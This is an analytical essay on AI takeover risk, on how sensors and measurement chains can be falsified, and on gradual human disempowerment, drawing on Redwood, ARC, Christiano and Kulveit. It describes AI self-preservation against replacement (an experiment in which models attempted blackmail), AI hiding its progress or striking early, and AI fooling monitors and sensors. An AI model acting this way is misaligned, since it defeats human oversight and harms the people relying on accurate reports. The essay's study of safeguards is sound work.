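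Being replaced matters less to an AI if its successor will want the same things. If any successor has an even chance of pursuing the AI's goals equally well, the value of waiting in the 20% row rises to about 36. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that an AI could rely on this. Two misaligned AI systems may have acquired their goals more or less by accident, so their goals might differ, and developers could deliberately change the training to make shared goals less likely. An AI that cares specifically about itself would gain nothing from a successor's success.

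A weak AI that fears replacement still has little chance of taking over. Redwood Research discusses early AI systems with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI might sabotage safety research or leave security holes for a successor to exploit, and people might be able to offer it a better deal. The most dangerous AI is one that has a real chance of taking over and expects to lose that chance soon.

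A 2025 experiment by Anthropic offers a little evidence of how models react to replacement. As *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes, the researchers gave models access to a fictional company's emails, from which a model could discover that another AI with different goals would replace it. In numerous cases the model acted against the company, sometimes by attempting blackmail. However, the situation was invented, and blackmail doesn't require a plan for running power stations afterward. The experiment makes it more plausible that a model would fear being replaced, but doesn't show that it would weigh that fear against its dependence on people.

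People would also have to decide whether to wait. Goldstein argues that a side that expects to become weaker has a reason to attack while it can still win, and that the rising side, foreseeing this, has a reason to strike first. If people saw an AI becoming self-sufficient, they might shut it down while they still could. Anticipating this, the AI could hide its progress or attack early. Promising not to replace the AI might prevent a desperate attack, but would also give it time to prepare a better one. People would need to combine the promise with limits on automation, or with a share of the benefits for the AI large enough to make even a late attack unattractive.

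### Killing people, ruling them and buying time

Dependence protects much better against extinction than against takeover. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, and two colleagues examined how an AI might kill everyone using nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would have to keep hunting down survivors after society had begun to collapse, with fewer and fewer people to help it. It would therefore need to be largely self-sufficient before it had killed everyone.

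*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* reaches a similar conclusion. An AI that wants the planet to itself needs robots that can operate without people, and if it built ordinary robots in the open, people could attack them before they were ready. In the essay's scenario, an AI secretly rules one country through human puppets and builds its robots there, perhaps in about a year. The year is a guess, and by the essay's own account such a large project would be difficult to hide. Dependence therefore gives an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but only until it is self-sufficient, and only if it cares about its future and judges its own abilities correctly.

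If an AI wants to rule living people, the fourth premise fails, because taking power needn't interrupt the work. The AI could leave most people in their jobs and change only who gives the orders. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats takeover and extinction separately for reasons like this. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that on average about half of all people would die. He calls the subject very speculative. One of his reasons an AI might spare people is that it could want human allies during a transition. *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions a reason for an AI to kill people, which is that survivors might build rival AI systems.

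An AI that needed human workers wouldn't need everyone. If it took 50 million people to run its power stations, factories and instruments, dependence would give the AI no reason to protect the other eight billion, except perhaps to keep the workers cooperative. It would also give the AI no reason to let the workers vote, travel or stop work. Dependence would make a takeover harder, because the AI would have to keep millions of people working while some of them tried to resist. But a takeover wouldn't be self-defeating in the way human extinction would, because the AI could keep the workers it needs.

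The most likely benefit of dependence is delay. If an AI would gain from waiting for better robots, people would have more time to discover its goals, improve their defenses or offer it a deal. The delay would be worth much less after a takeover because, as Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out, an AI would have no need to hurry once people had lost control.

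A patient AI might also give people little warning. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argues that people would take a failed takeover far more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence that an AI was misaligned. An AI that waited until it was likely to win might never make a failed attempt. Meanwhile, its chance of sustaining itself would rise with every factory and laboratory that people automated. In the worked example, people could keep a secure AI from ever gaining by an attack if they held that chance below 0.5, but companies would have to turn down profitable automation.

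## Operating an instrument without controlling what it reports

A company that turned down automation and kept its technicians would still depend on them, but the technicians might not control the readings. A technician needs access to a sensor to maintain it, but someone could change its reading with access to any one point between the air around the sensor and the screen where people read the result.

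### Who could change a temperature reading

Someone can falsify a temperature reading without touching the thermometer's electronics. Readings from an automated station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, run by the French weather service Météo-France, jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6, 2026, and by 5°C on the evening of April 15 (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). Each spike set the day's highest temperature at the site. The airport needs these readings to operate safely, but the betting website Polymarket also used them to settle bets on the daily high. An anonymous user who had bet on 22°C won $21,398 on April 15 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Météo-France filed a formal complaint about "tampering of an automated data processing system" (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering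 with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*).

Warming the air beside a working thermometer would produce a jump like this, and technicians who inspected the instrument the next day would find nothing wrong with it. Meteorologists became suspicious because the airport was suddenly hotter than anywhere else in Paris, and concluded that the rise could not be natural. A false rise of half a degree would have been much harder to spot, and on some days would be enough to win a bet.

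A government or network operator can interfere later, when the readings leave the site. On August 8, 2019, an explosion killed several people at a Russian navy test range near Nyonoksa. Two nearby stations that check the air for radioactive particles then stopped sending data to the international organization in Vienna that monitors for secret nuclear tests. Two more soon stopped as well, according to the South China Morning Post. Russian authorities spoke vaguely of network problems (Arms Control Wonk, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, 2019) and said they had no obligation to share the data. Anne Pellegrino, an expert at the James Martin Center in California, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording. If so, the station staff could have done their jobs properly while the organization received nothing. The organization at least knew that data were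 missing, whereas a plausible false number would have attracted less attention.

| Point in the chain | Who could change the report | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Air around the sensor | Anyone who can get close | Forecasters who compare nearby stations |
| Sensor and calibration | Technicians or the manufacturer | Someone with a separately calibrated instrument |
| Transmission | The network operator, a government or an intruder | The recipient, if data stop arriving or fail a security check |
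| Processing | Whoever writes or runs the software | Someone who kept the raw readings |
| Archive | Database administrators | Someone with an older copy |
| Display | Whoever controls the screens | Someone who can look at the equipment itself |

The technicians who maintain the instrument control only one of these points, and a single change further along the chain can affect many more readings. Editing a forecasting center's assimilation software could distort the whole analysis, whereas heating a thermometer can corrupt only that thermometer's readings.

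### Normal readings from a failing plant

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it. Experts told The New York Times that the United States and Israel had developed the worm together. According to the newspaper's account, summarized in AFP's *Israel tested Stuxnet on Iran, with US help* (2011), one part of the worm made the centrifuges spin out of control. Another secretly recorded the plant during normal operation and played the recordings back to the operators during the sabotage, so that nothing appeared wrong.

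The operators had the keys, the spare parts and the ability to shut the machines down, which would have given them plenty of leverage in a labor dispute. But they saw no reason on their screens to use this physical control, so it did not protect the plant.

Broken machines were harder to hide than bad readings. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used quarterly reports by international nuclear inspectors to work out what had happened. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this type often break, at a rate of up to 10% a year according to officials close to the inspectors. With 8,692 installed at the peak, that would mean at most about 220 failures in three months, so normal breakage would not explain the loss of 1,000.

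The inspectors' counts showed that something had gone wrong, but didn't show the cause. A batch of badly made parts could also have caused the failures. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, which helped conceal the damage. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a proven one. Someone who counts machines doesn't have to trust the control room's screens, but may still take months to find out that the screens are wrong.

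### What happened when China automated its pollution monitors

In China, the people who ran the air pollution monitors had a reason to falsify the data. The central government judged local officials partly on air pollution, and their promotions depended on meeting its targets. Local environmental bureaus collected the readings and the central government did not check them, so an official could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number.

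From 2012 the government connected the monitors to a national system that sent readings to the capital in real time and raised an alert when readings from nearby stations were inconsistent. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) used data from 654 stations in 123 cities to study how this affected reported levels of PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometers across. The cities kept the same PM10 instruments and method of measurement, and the main change was in who could alter a reading on its way to the government.

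Pollution varies with the weather, but it should not jump on the exact day a city connects its monitors. The researchers therefore fitted one trend to the readings before that day and another to the readings after it, and measured the gap between the two trends on that day. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump, and neither did the pollution monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities.

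Officials might have hidden past cheating by choosing a month with clean air for the switch. To allow for this, Greenstone and colleagues looked separately at the 84 cities that made the switch on one of the government's two deadlines, and found a larger jump of 57 micrograms. Both deadlines fell on January 1, during the most polluted season, so winter smog may have contributed to that figure. But when the researchers followed cities for a year after the switch and compared them with cities that had not yet switched, reported pollution was still roughly a quarter to a third higher.

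Other pollutants provide the best evidence that people had been changing the numbers. PM10 determined a city's score on the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so an official gained little by understating anything else. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulfur dioxide did not clearly change. A technical fault in the old reporting system would probably not have mainly affected the pollutant that mattered most for promotions.

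Only some cities cheated. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports a statistically significant increase in 33 of the 74 cities with enough data to analyze separately, with an average increase of 28.2 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to understate their pollution more.

The false readings also stayed in the archive after the cheating stopped. The researchers trained a neural network on the later, more reliable data and used it to estimate what the old readings should have been. On average, the corrected levels were 29% higher than the reported ones. An AI trained on the original archive would learn that Chinese cities used to have much cleaner air than they did.

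### Fewer people who can cheat

The Chinese reform is a strong argument for automation. It took reporting away from hundreds of local officials who had a reason to falsify the reports, without replacing any PM10 instruments. An AI that ran a measuring network honestly could improve on human reporting in the same way.

But the reform also gave the central government more control, because officials in the capital can now operate measurement and transmission remotely. If someone there changed the software to reduce every reading by 20%, the alerts would not catch it, because neighboring stations would still agree with one another. Before automation, a falsifier would have needed the cooperation of officials in city after city, and many of them might have refused or told someone.

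Greenstone and colleagues found no sign of manipulation after automation. Readings did not cluster around the official limits, as they might if someone were adjusting them to pass. This check would miss a 20% cut to every reading, but satellite data and measurements from foreign consulates could reveal one. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings of fine particles. These usually showed worse pollution than the official statistics, and they helped make the public doubt those statistics in the first place.

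Automation improved the data because the central government wanted accurate readings more than the mayors did. An AI judged by the same readings could have the mayors' motive to distort them and the central government's control over the software. One inexpensive safeguard would be to let local staff read each instrument on site and publish the raw numbers themselves. Although they could not stop someone from altering the national figures, they could show that the figures no longer matched the instruments.

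### Five sensors and one computer

Engineers often protect a measurement by installing several sensors. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of being able to corrupt any one sensor, and success with one makes no difference to the others. The chance of being able to corrupt all five is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Now suppose all five send their readings through one processing system, which the attacker has a 0.05 chance of being able to corrupt. The attacker can ignore the sensors and change the results there, so the risk is at least 0.05, or 5,000 times higher.

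| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can falsify the whole result |
|---|---|
| One sensor, incorruptible processing | 0.1 |
| Five sensors, incorruptible processing | 0.00001 |
| Five sensors, one processing system | About 0.05 |
| Ten sensors, one processing system | About 0.05 |
| Five sensors, two independent processing systems that people compare | About 0.0025 |

Doubling the number of sensors to ten achieves almost nothing here, while a second processing system cuts the risk by a factor of 20.

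The figure of one in 100,000 also assumes that people investigate whenever the sensors disagree. If they accept the majority reading instead, an attacker needs to corrupt only three of the five, and the chance of that is about 0.0086, or 860 times higher. Investigating every disagreement is safer but costs more. In this example there is a 41% chance that the attacker can corrupt at least one sensor, and uncorrupted sensors break too. Staff who respond to frequent alarms may eventually ignore them.

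Real sensors are rarely independent. If five thermometers come from one manufacturer, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of corrupting the first and, if that succeeds, a 0.5 chance with each of the others. The chance of corrupting all five is then 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.006, which is 625 times the 0.1⁵ chance for independent sensors.

In May 2026, about 400,000 home weather stations in France stopped working at once, as franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* (2026) describes. The manufacturer, La Crosse Technology, had fallen out with eMessage, the company that broadcast weather information to the stations, and the signal stopped. All the stations relied on one contract, and their owners could not fix them by changing the batteries.

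The four Russian radiation detectors were all under the same government. If each had a 5% chance of being offline on a given day for unrelated reasons, all four would be offline together on only about one day in 160,000. When supposedly independent instruments fail at the same time, a shared cause is usually a better explanation than chance. The best backup is often a different kind of instrument under different management. In China, the satellites and consulates provided this kind of backup.

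### Making tampering harder than the job

ARC, a research group founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers how well this kind of protection could work against a very capable AI. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* begins with an AI that chooses plans by predicting what the sensors will show. If fooling the sensors is easier than doing the job, the AI may choose a plan that fools them.

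ARC would prefer to catch this by examining the AI's internal workings, since tampering and success are different causes of a good reading. But the AI may not distinguish between them when it predicts the reading. ARC compares this to Pierre de Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number a, multiply n copies of it together, and divide by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every choice of a. Someone who knew primes only as numbers that pass this test could not tell 561 from a real one. Similarly, an AI might predict that the sensors will show a safe room without representing whether the room is safe. ARC's essay gives about a 20% chance that a general mathematical result could rule this problem out.

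One alternative is to harden the sensors until tampering is more difficult than the task. People would install many redundant sensors, study every way of fooling them, and have teams try to break them. Suppose a vaccine store gets warm because its compressor has failed. Repairing the compressor takes ten hours, and fooling the one thermometer takes an hour. If people add four thermometers of different kinds, and each takes three hours to fool, tampering takes 13 hours and the repair becomes the easier option. Sensors must be harder to fool when the AI's job is harder, so the same thermometers would offer little protection if the repair took 1,000 hours.

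ARC gives several reasons for hope. People could use other AI systems to design the sensors and look for weaknesses. They would only have to judge whether a particular set of actions and readings might involve tampering, and could reject anything suspicious, so they wouldn't need a sensor that could detect every possible disaster. Many of the most worrying plans involve an AI building or recruiting a helper to do the tampering, and people could watch for that too.

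ARC is still uneasy about relying on this approach. If a "reading" is whatever ends up in a data center's files, an AI that took over could erase all the evidence by rewriting them. ARC also finds it frightening to live with powerful AI systems that would tamper if they could and are held back only by physical defenses, because one mistaken assumption could let them through. If people fix each weakness as they find it, the AI may work well for years, until it finds a way to tamper that nobody can detect and abruptly disempowers people.

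### A diamond that answers questions

Cryptography could make some sensors much harder to fool. In one proposal's example, a camera guards a diamond in a vault. The owners put a tiny electronic tag containing a secret number inside the diamond. A laser sends the tag a new random question many times a second, and the tag uses the secret to compute the answer and flashes it to the camera. With a method called a zero-knowledge proof, the tag can show that it has the secret without revealing anything about it. A thief would have to extract the secret, or reroute the questions and answers, in the instant between two frames of a high-speed camera.

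This would defeat simple playback of the kind Stuxnet used. If each question is one of a million possibilities, a recording of yesterday's answer has a one-in-a-million chance of matching today's question. The method also protects the link between the vault and the data center, because someone who intercepts the signal can't invent the right answers.

But the answers prove only that something with the secret is still responding. If a thief could separate the tag from the diamond without damaging the tag, it could stay in the vault and keep answering correctly. The owners could design the tag to destroy its secret if someone tampers with it, but it would then need a sensor to detect that, and an attacker could try to fool the sensor too.

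A proof of presence also doesn't show the other conditions people care about. A tag can't show that the vaccines in a box are cold, or that the person wearing it is healthy or free. Cryptographically signing the airport thermometer's readings would not have stopped someone from warming the air around it. The signature would have correctly confirmed that the false reading came from the real thermometer.

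### Catching the early attempts

Christiano is fairly optimistic about catching less sophisticated tampering. He argues that most plausible ways to corrupt sensors involve intermediate stages that leave hints a weaker AI could recognize. Developers could then give such plans a low score in training, so the stronger AI learns to avoid them. He expects this to stop working eventually, but only when AI is very advanced.

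An AI seems unlikely to go from never tampering to fooling every sensor perfectly in one step. An attacker who needs to defeat five different instruments will probably make mistakes on some first. At Charles de Gaulle airport, the first temperature spike had been in the station's records for nine days when the second occurred. People or a fairly simple program could search for similar spikes across thousands of stations.

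The weakness is that penalties for detected cheating can teach a model to hide it. Developers could therefore use some detectors only to decide whether to stop and investigate, and never to train the model.

The weaker AI would also need its own access to the raw readings. If it received them through software the stronger AI controlled, it could be misled as badly as the operators at Natanz were, even if it was very good at recognizing tampering.

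## How people could give up measurement by choice

People who run an instrument might willingly hand the job over to an AI because it costs less and makes fewer mistakes. The AI would then have no need to deceive them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a long series of such decisions could leave humanity with almost no influence over its future, even if no AI ever tried to gain power. They write about the economy, culture and governments. Applying their argument to sensors and laboratories is an inference, and some steps in that inference are better supported than others.

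### Why institutions serve people

Companies and governments do what people want partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for human work and thought is a less visible but more important reason. Their example is coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas supply because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their labor. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

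If AI systems did all this work, a strike would cost an employer nothing and an automated army would do as its commanders told it. Nobody would have to plan this. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster rival, and a country that did the same might fall behind its enemies. Each AI system could follow its instructions perfectly while people as a group got less of what they wanted over time. In the milder version, people might not notice for a long time, because they would grow richer as their influence shrank. In the severe version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

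Being needed has often given people little protection. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of the argument but points out that many dictatorships relied on human labor and still treated people terribly. A ruler who needs labor mainly has to keep enough people alive and able to work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove even this constraint.

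### Governments that live on oil

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use these countries to show what happens when a state needs its people less. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can spend the oil money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. By contrast, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and their investment in education helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to invest in education.

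The comparison may understate the danger, because oil states still need the people who run the wells, as Iran's striking oil workers showed in 1978, while a fully automated economy might not need anyone. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before the oil arrived, so strong institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them.

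Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning suggests that an AI-funded government would have less incentive to measure its people, though they don't discuss what it would choose to measure. Governments count people and monitor their health partly because they want taxpayers, workers and recruits. A government that needed none of these would still want accurate readings from its power stations and data centers, but it would have less reason to pay for tests of lead in children's blood. If it stopped the tests, parents might never find out why their children were ill.

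### From cheaper sensors to reports nobody can check

People could begin to give up measurement through savings that almost anyone would approve. An automatic launcher can release weather balloons in places where few people want to live, a robotic laboratory can run all night, and better software can make the loss of instruments harder to notice.

Skilled people then leave, and nobody replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues call one cause "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect machines to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, even if the machines aren't ready. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar chain proposed by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people hand over work because they are less efficient than AI, lose their own abilities, and find it increasingly hard to resist. Rising wages wouldn't mean that the remaining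 jobs were secure. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines have taken over every task.

Suppose a weather service has 100 people who can run its instruments without AI. It stops hiring, and 8% of them leave each year. If the service later starts hiring again, each expert can train one newcomer every two years, so the number of experts doubles every two years.

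| Years without hiring | Experts left | Time needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 2.4 years |
| 20 | 19 | 4.8 years |
| 30 | 8 | 7.2 years |
| Until the last expert leaves | 0 | Nobody is left to teach |

For decades after its decision, the service could reverse it within a few years. After the last expert left, people would have to work out the skills from manuals or ask the AI to teach them.

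Losing some skills matters much more than losing others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't count this as disempowerment, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. By that standard, a weather service could safely forget how to fill a balloon by hand, but forgetting how to tell a faulty temperature reading from a real one would be much more serious.

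The remaining staff would rely on summaries. They partly do already, since nobody at ECMWF reads 20 million observations before a forecast. But people there understand the software that combines the observations, and they can examine a suspicious one. If an AI wrote the software, chose which readings to show and explained any oddities, the staff could judge its summary only by whether it seemed reasonable. To test it, they would need the raw readings, the skill to interpret them and an instrument that the AI didn't operate, but earlier cost-cutting might have eliminated both the skill and the instrument.

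Whether people would lose all independent checks depends on what the instrument measures. Anyone can see whether yesterday's forecast of rain was right, but few people could discover for themselves that a chemical was slowly building up in their drinking water. The inference is therefore strongest for hazards that people can't see, hear or smell.

### Christiano's story

In 2021 Paul Christiano wrote a short story about a society that works hard to keep its measurements reliable and fails. AI systems begin by running factories, warehouses and construction sites. Soon they also design the factories, decide which companies to invest in and produce the audits that guide those decisions. Investors make a lot of money. American defense officials want the boom to continue because they fear that falling even a few years behind China would make the United States irrelevant.

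People can no longer understand the designs, so they judge AI by results. Their investments grow, customers like the products, and war games show that American cities are safe. Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. A factory conspires with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it, as long as the messages leaving the city still indicate that all is well.

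People respond to each failure with a sensible fix. Developers penalize AI systems for frauds that come to light later, so the systems learn to avoid anything people will eventually discover. Auditors audit other auditors. If someone interferes with one camera, a hundred others can record it. When drones threaten to make theft and kidnapping untraceable, new rules and many more cameras ensure that someone is liable for every attack. Cities stay safe, although hardly anyone understands how the rules work.

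By this time machines build the sensors, install them and run the communication lines. Most factories make parts for other automated factories. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would fall hopelessly behind militarily. People are also healthier and happier than before, by every measure they have. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components they don't understand, and can't tell whether it makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained by developers to be more skeptical, always report one but can never explain it, and people stop paying attention to the warnings.

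Eventually the whole system for detecting problems breaks down without leaving a trace in any report. Machines plant security flaws in some sensors and destroy others. They seize the data centers and replace the training data with endless perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

The people in the story harden their sensors about as thoroughly as possible. But they can only train AI systems to do well on measurements they already have. To improve the measurements, someone has to think of a new way things could go wrong unnoticed, and people do this slowly while the automated economy keeps speeding up. By the end, they have far more sensors and understand them much less.

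Christiano did not present the story as his main forecast. Compared with what he expected, aligning AI is harder in the story, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He guessed that the change from a slightly strange world to a transformed one would take 3 to 30 years. A slower change would make the story much less frightening, because people would have more time to solve the problems.

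The story only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues, because its AI systems are misaligned from the start. Each looks for whatever people will later judge to be good, rather than what is good for them. Christiano explained in a discussion of the story that a well-aligned watchdog would tell people how the sensors might fail and advise them on how to prevent it. His society gives up its understanding by choice, but this leads to catastrophe only because the AI systems are misaligned.

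### AI systems that can leave the sensors alone

The AI systems in the main story care about how things look to people, so they eventually have to corrupt every sensor. Christiano also describes AI systems with other goals. One might care only about the data fed to a particular copy of itself, so it would need to control the machines that hold that copy, but not all the world's cameras at once.

Another AI might have an unrelated goal and do well in training only so that it could gain power later. It could leave every instrument accurate, as long as people could no longer take back the resources it controlled. People might then have accurate measurements of their own defeat. Christiano expects failures of this kind to come somewhat earlier than those in the main story. Researchers might have more technical ways to prevent them, but adding or hardening sensors would help much less.

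Keeping control of measurement would therefore not be enough. A country could have an excellent human-run network of instruments and still have handed over the factories, power stations and weapons it would need to act on what it learned.

### Can owners change what their AI does?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that AI would end up with the money. People own the companies and machines, so they would receive the income that no longer goes to workers. If AI systems did earn large wages, governments could tax away more than half and give it to people. Leaders who had solved the alignment problem would have truthful assistants to warn them if they were losing control, and the United States, China and the main AI companies have few enough leaders to make a deal. The author expects power to end up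 with a small group of people, and guesses that either this or a disaster caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to aligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all people would lose their influence, but it doesn't show that those who own almost nothing would keep theirs. A small group of owners could keep excellent readings for themselves and let everyone else rely on summaries.

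Ownership also protects people only if they know what their property is doing. The client in Christiano's story had the right to move the money out of the Ponzi scheme, but saw no reason to until it was too late. The critique suggests that people could stay competitive by letting AI systems make money for them without oversight. That would work if the AI were truthful, but if it were even slightly dishonest, the owner would need an independent source of information to know when to step in.

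Mowshowitz expects competition to push owners further, because an AI that acts by itself is more efficient than one that waits for permission, so people who insist on giving permission will lose to those who don't. Human overseers who don't understand a decision, and who may lose their jobs if they slow things down, will probably approve it. This argument is convincing for fast decisions, such as stock trades, but less convincing for measurement, because an owner can check a sample of last month's readings without delaying anything.

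The critique also argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. The reform of China's pollution monitors supports this argument, but researchers needed readings from satellites and foreign consulates to confirm that the reform had worked.

### Will law and property protect people?

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) compares people who hope to live off an AI economy with the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats began with most of the capital and control of politics, but within 100 to 200 years they had become unimportant, in many countries without violence. Industrialists who started with much less overtook them because factories could earn far more than farmland. Similarly, owning today's laboratories and weather stations may bring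 little power if the most valuable readings come from instruments that nobody has invented yet.

But the aristocrats lost their position to other people. AI systems would benefit in the same way only if they owned the new capital or controlled it in practice. In the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi argues that people should give AIs property rights, so that AIs come to rely on the property system and have a reason to preserve it. These rights would also let an AI take control of a measuring network by buying it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI systems may own. Even an AI that relied on property law might support changes that protected its own property but not people's, since many past legal systems protected only some groups.

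A narrower rule might be easier to keep. A government could forbid whoever operates the main network, whether a person, a company or an AI, from buying the last independent one. This would leave most of the economy alone and stop someone from quietly buying both the readings and the means of checking them.

### Would people resist, or pay for honest readings?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also organize, protest and change their minds. Jedlička cites the historian Roland, who compares an invention to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Beliefs can matter as much as facts. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widespread belief that AI was about to take over could likewise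 cause major conflict before any AI could take over.

The complaints in Congress about late US weather balloons were a small example of people objecting to worse measurement. Outsiders could complain because they knew when each sounding should arrive and could see that it hadn't. It would be much harder to notice that an AI-written summary had become slightly less truthful, and few people are likely to campaign for a calibration laboratory. Christiano's characters also respond to every failure they discover, but their responses only delay the disaster.

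Self-interest might do more than protest to preserve human-run measurement. Suppose two insurance companies start at equal size. The first relies entirely on AI-run instruments and grows by 10% a year, while the second pays for independent checks and grows by 7%. After 20 years, the second has only about 37% of their combined business. But each year the first might risk losing half its value because of false readings that checks would have caught. If the chance of that loss is above about 5.5% a year, the second company does better on average.

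Companies have a good reason to pay for checks while AI makes frequent, expensive mistakes. As AI improves, its mistakes become rarer and the checks look like a waste of money, even though a mistake by a more powerful AI could do far more damage. Companies also have little reason to look for errors that hurt only their neighbors or that no one will notice for 30 years, so governments would have to pay for those checks.

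### How much measurement should people keep?

A government could maintain a minimum network of instruments that people run without AI. If the network were only for checking on AI, it could be small, because it wouldn't need to be able to replace the whole automated network. Suppose an AI falsifies the readings from 10 of 1,000 automated stations. If inspectors with their own thermometers visit 50 randomly chosen stations each month, they have a 40% chance of reaching at least one of the ten in the first month and a 99.8% chance within a year. They would have to choose the stations by rolling dice, or in some other way that the AI couldn't predict.

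A network that gave people leverage would have to be much larger, because the AI would have to lose something important if the network stopped. At an assumed $500 a launch, launching two balloons a day from each of the 92 US stations would cost about $34 million a year, but the AIFS would lose little without them. To keep AI dependent, governments would have to leave people in charge of satellites, laboratories and much else, and prevent anyone from building automated substitutes.

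Inspections costing a few million dollars would probably last longer than a ban on robotic laboratories. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI usually sacrifice something valuable, and that the more they sacrifice, the harder companies will try to get around them. Hardly anyone would be tempted to cheat on the inspections. A ban could delay new medicines, and if only one country adopted it, the research could move elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps.

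"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests a progressive tax on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. Mowshowitz supports the tax but wonders how governments would define AI revenue once most people worked under AI direction. The tax would also recreate the problem of the oil states, because governments would depend on revenue from the industry they inspect. If inspectors found a fault that closed a large AI company, their own government would lose revenue, so it might prefer less thorough inspections. Fees paid by many countries to an international body would make it harder for any one government to cut the inspectors' funding. Airlines and insurers, which lose money when readings are wrong, could also contribute.

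### Practicing without AI

Paying experts to stay is not enough if they never use their skills. A weather service could have a small team make its own analysis from raw readings every week and compare it with the AI's. At an assumed $200,000 a person, a team of 20 would cost $4 million a year. Recruiting talented people for work that a machine does faster and better might be harder than funding the team.

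The service could also rehearse running its instruments with the AI switched off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing over decisions is not permanent disempowerment as long as people have a realistic way to restore their control. A rehearsal would test whether they have one. Staff might discover that the manual procedure requires a password stored on an AI-run server, or that nobody makes a certain spare part any more. The rehearsal should last for days because some faults, like the one in NIST's backup generator, take that long to appear.

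Staff could rehearse alongside the normal service, so that the public still received good storm warnings. But they would then miss any hidden dependence on AI systems still running in the background. Shutting those systems down would reveal more but make forecasts worse, so managers would probably schedule it for a calm season.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure disempowerment itself, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that heavy use of AI doesn't show a loss of control. A programmer who has AI write all the code may simply be getting more done. The essay suggests planting errors that human overseers should catch. If they catch 45 out of 50 one year and 20 out of 50 three years later, they have started to approve work automatically. A commenter on the essay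 warns that planted errors won't reveal every weakness, because an organization may respond slowly to a fault that its staff identify, or ignore it for fear of legal liability.

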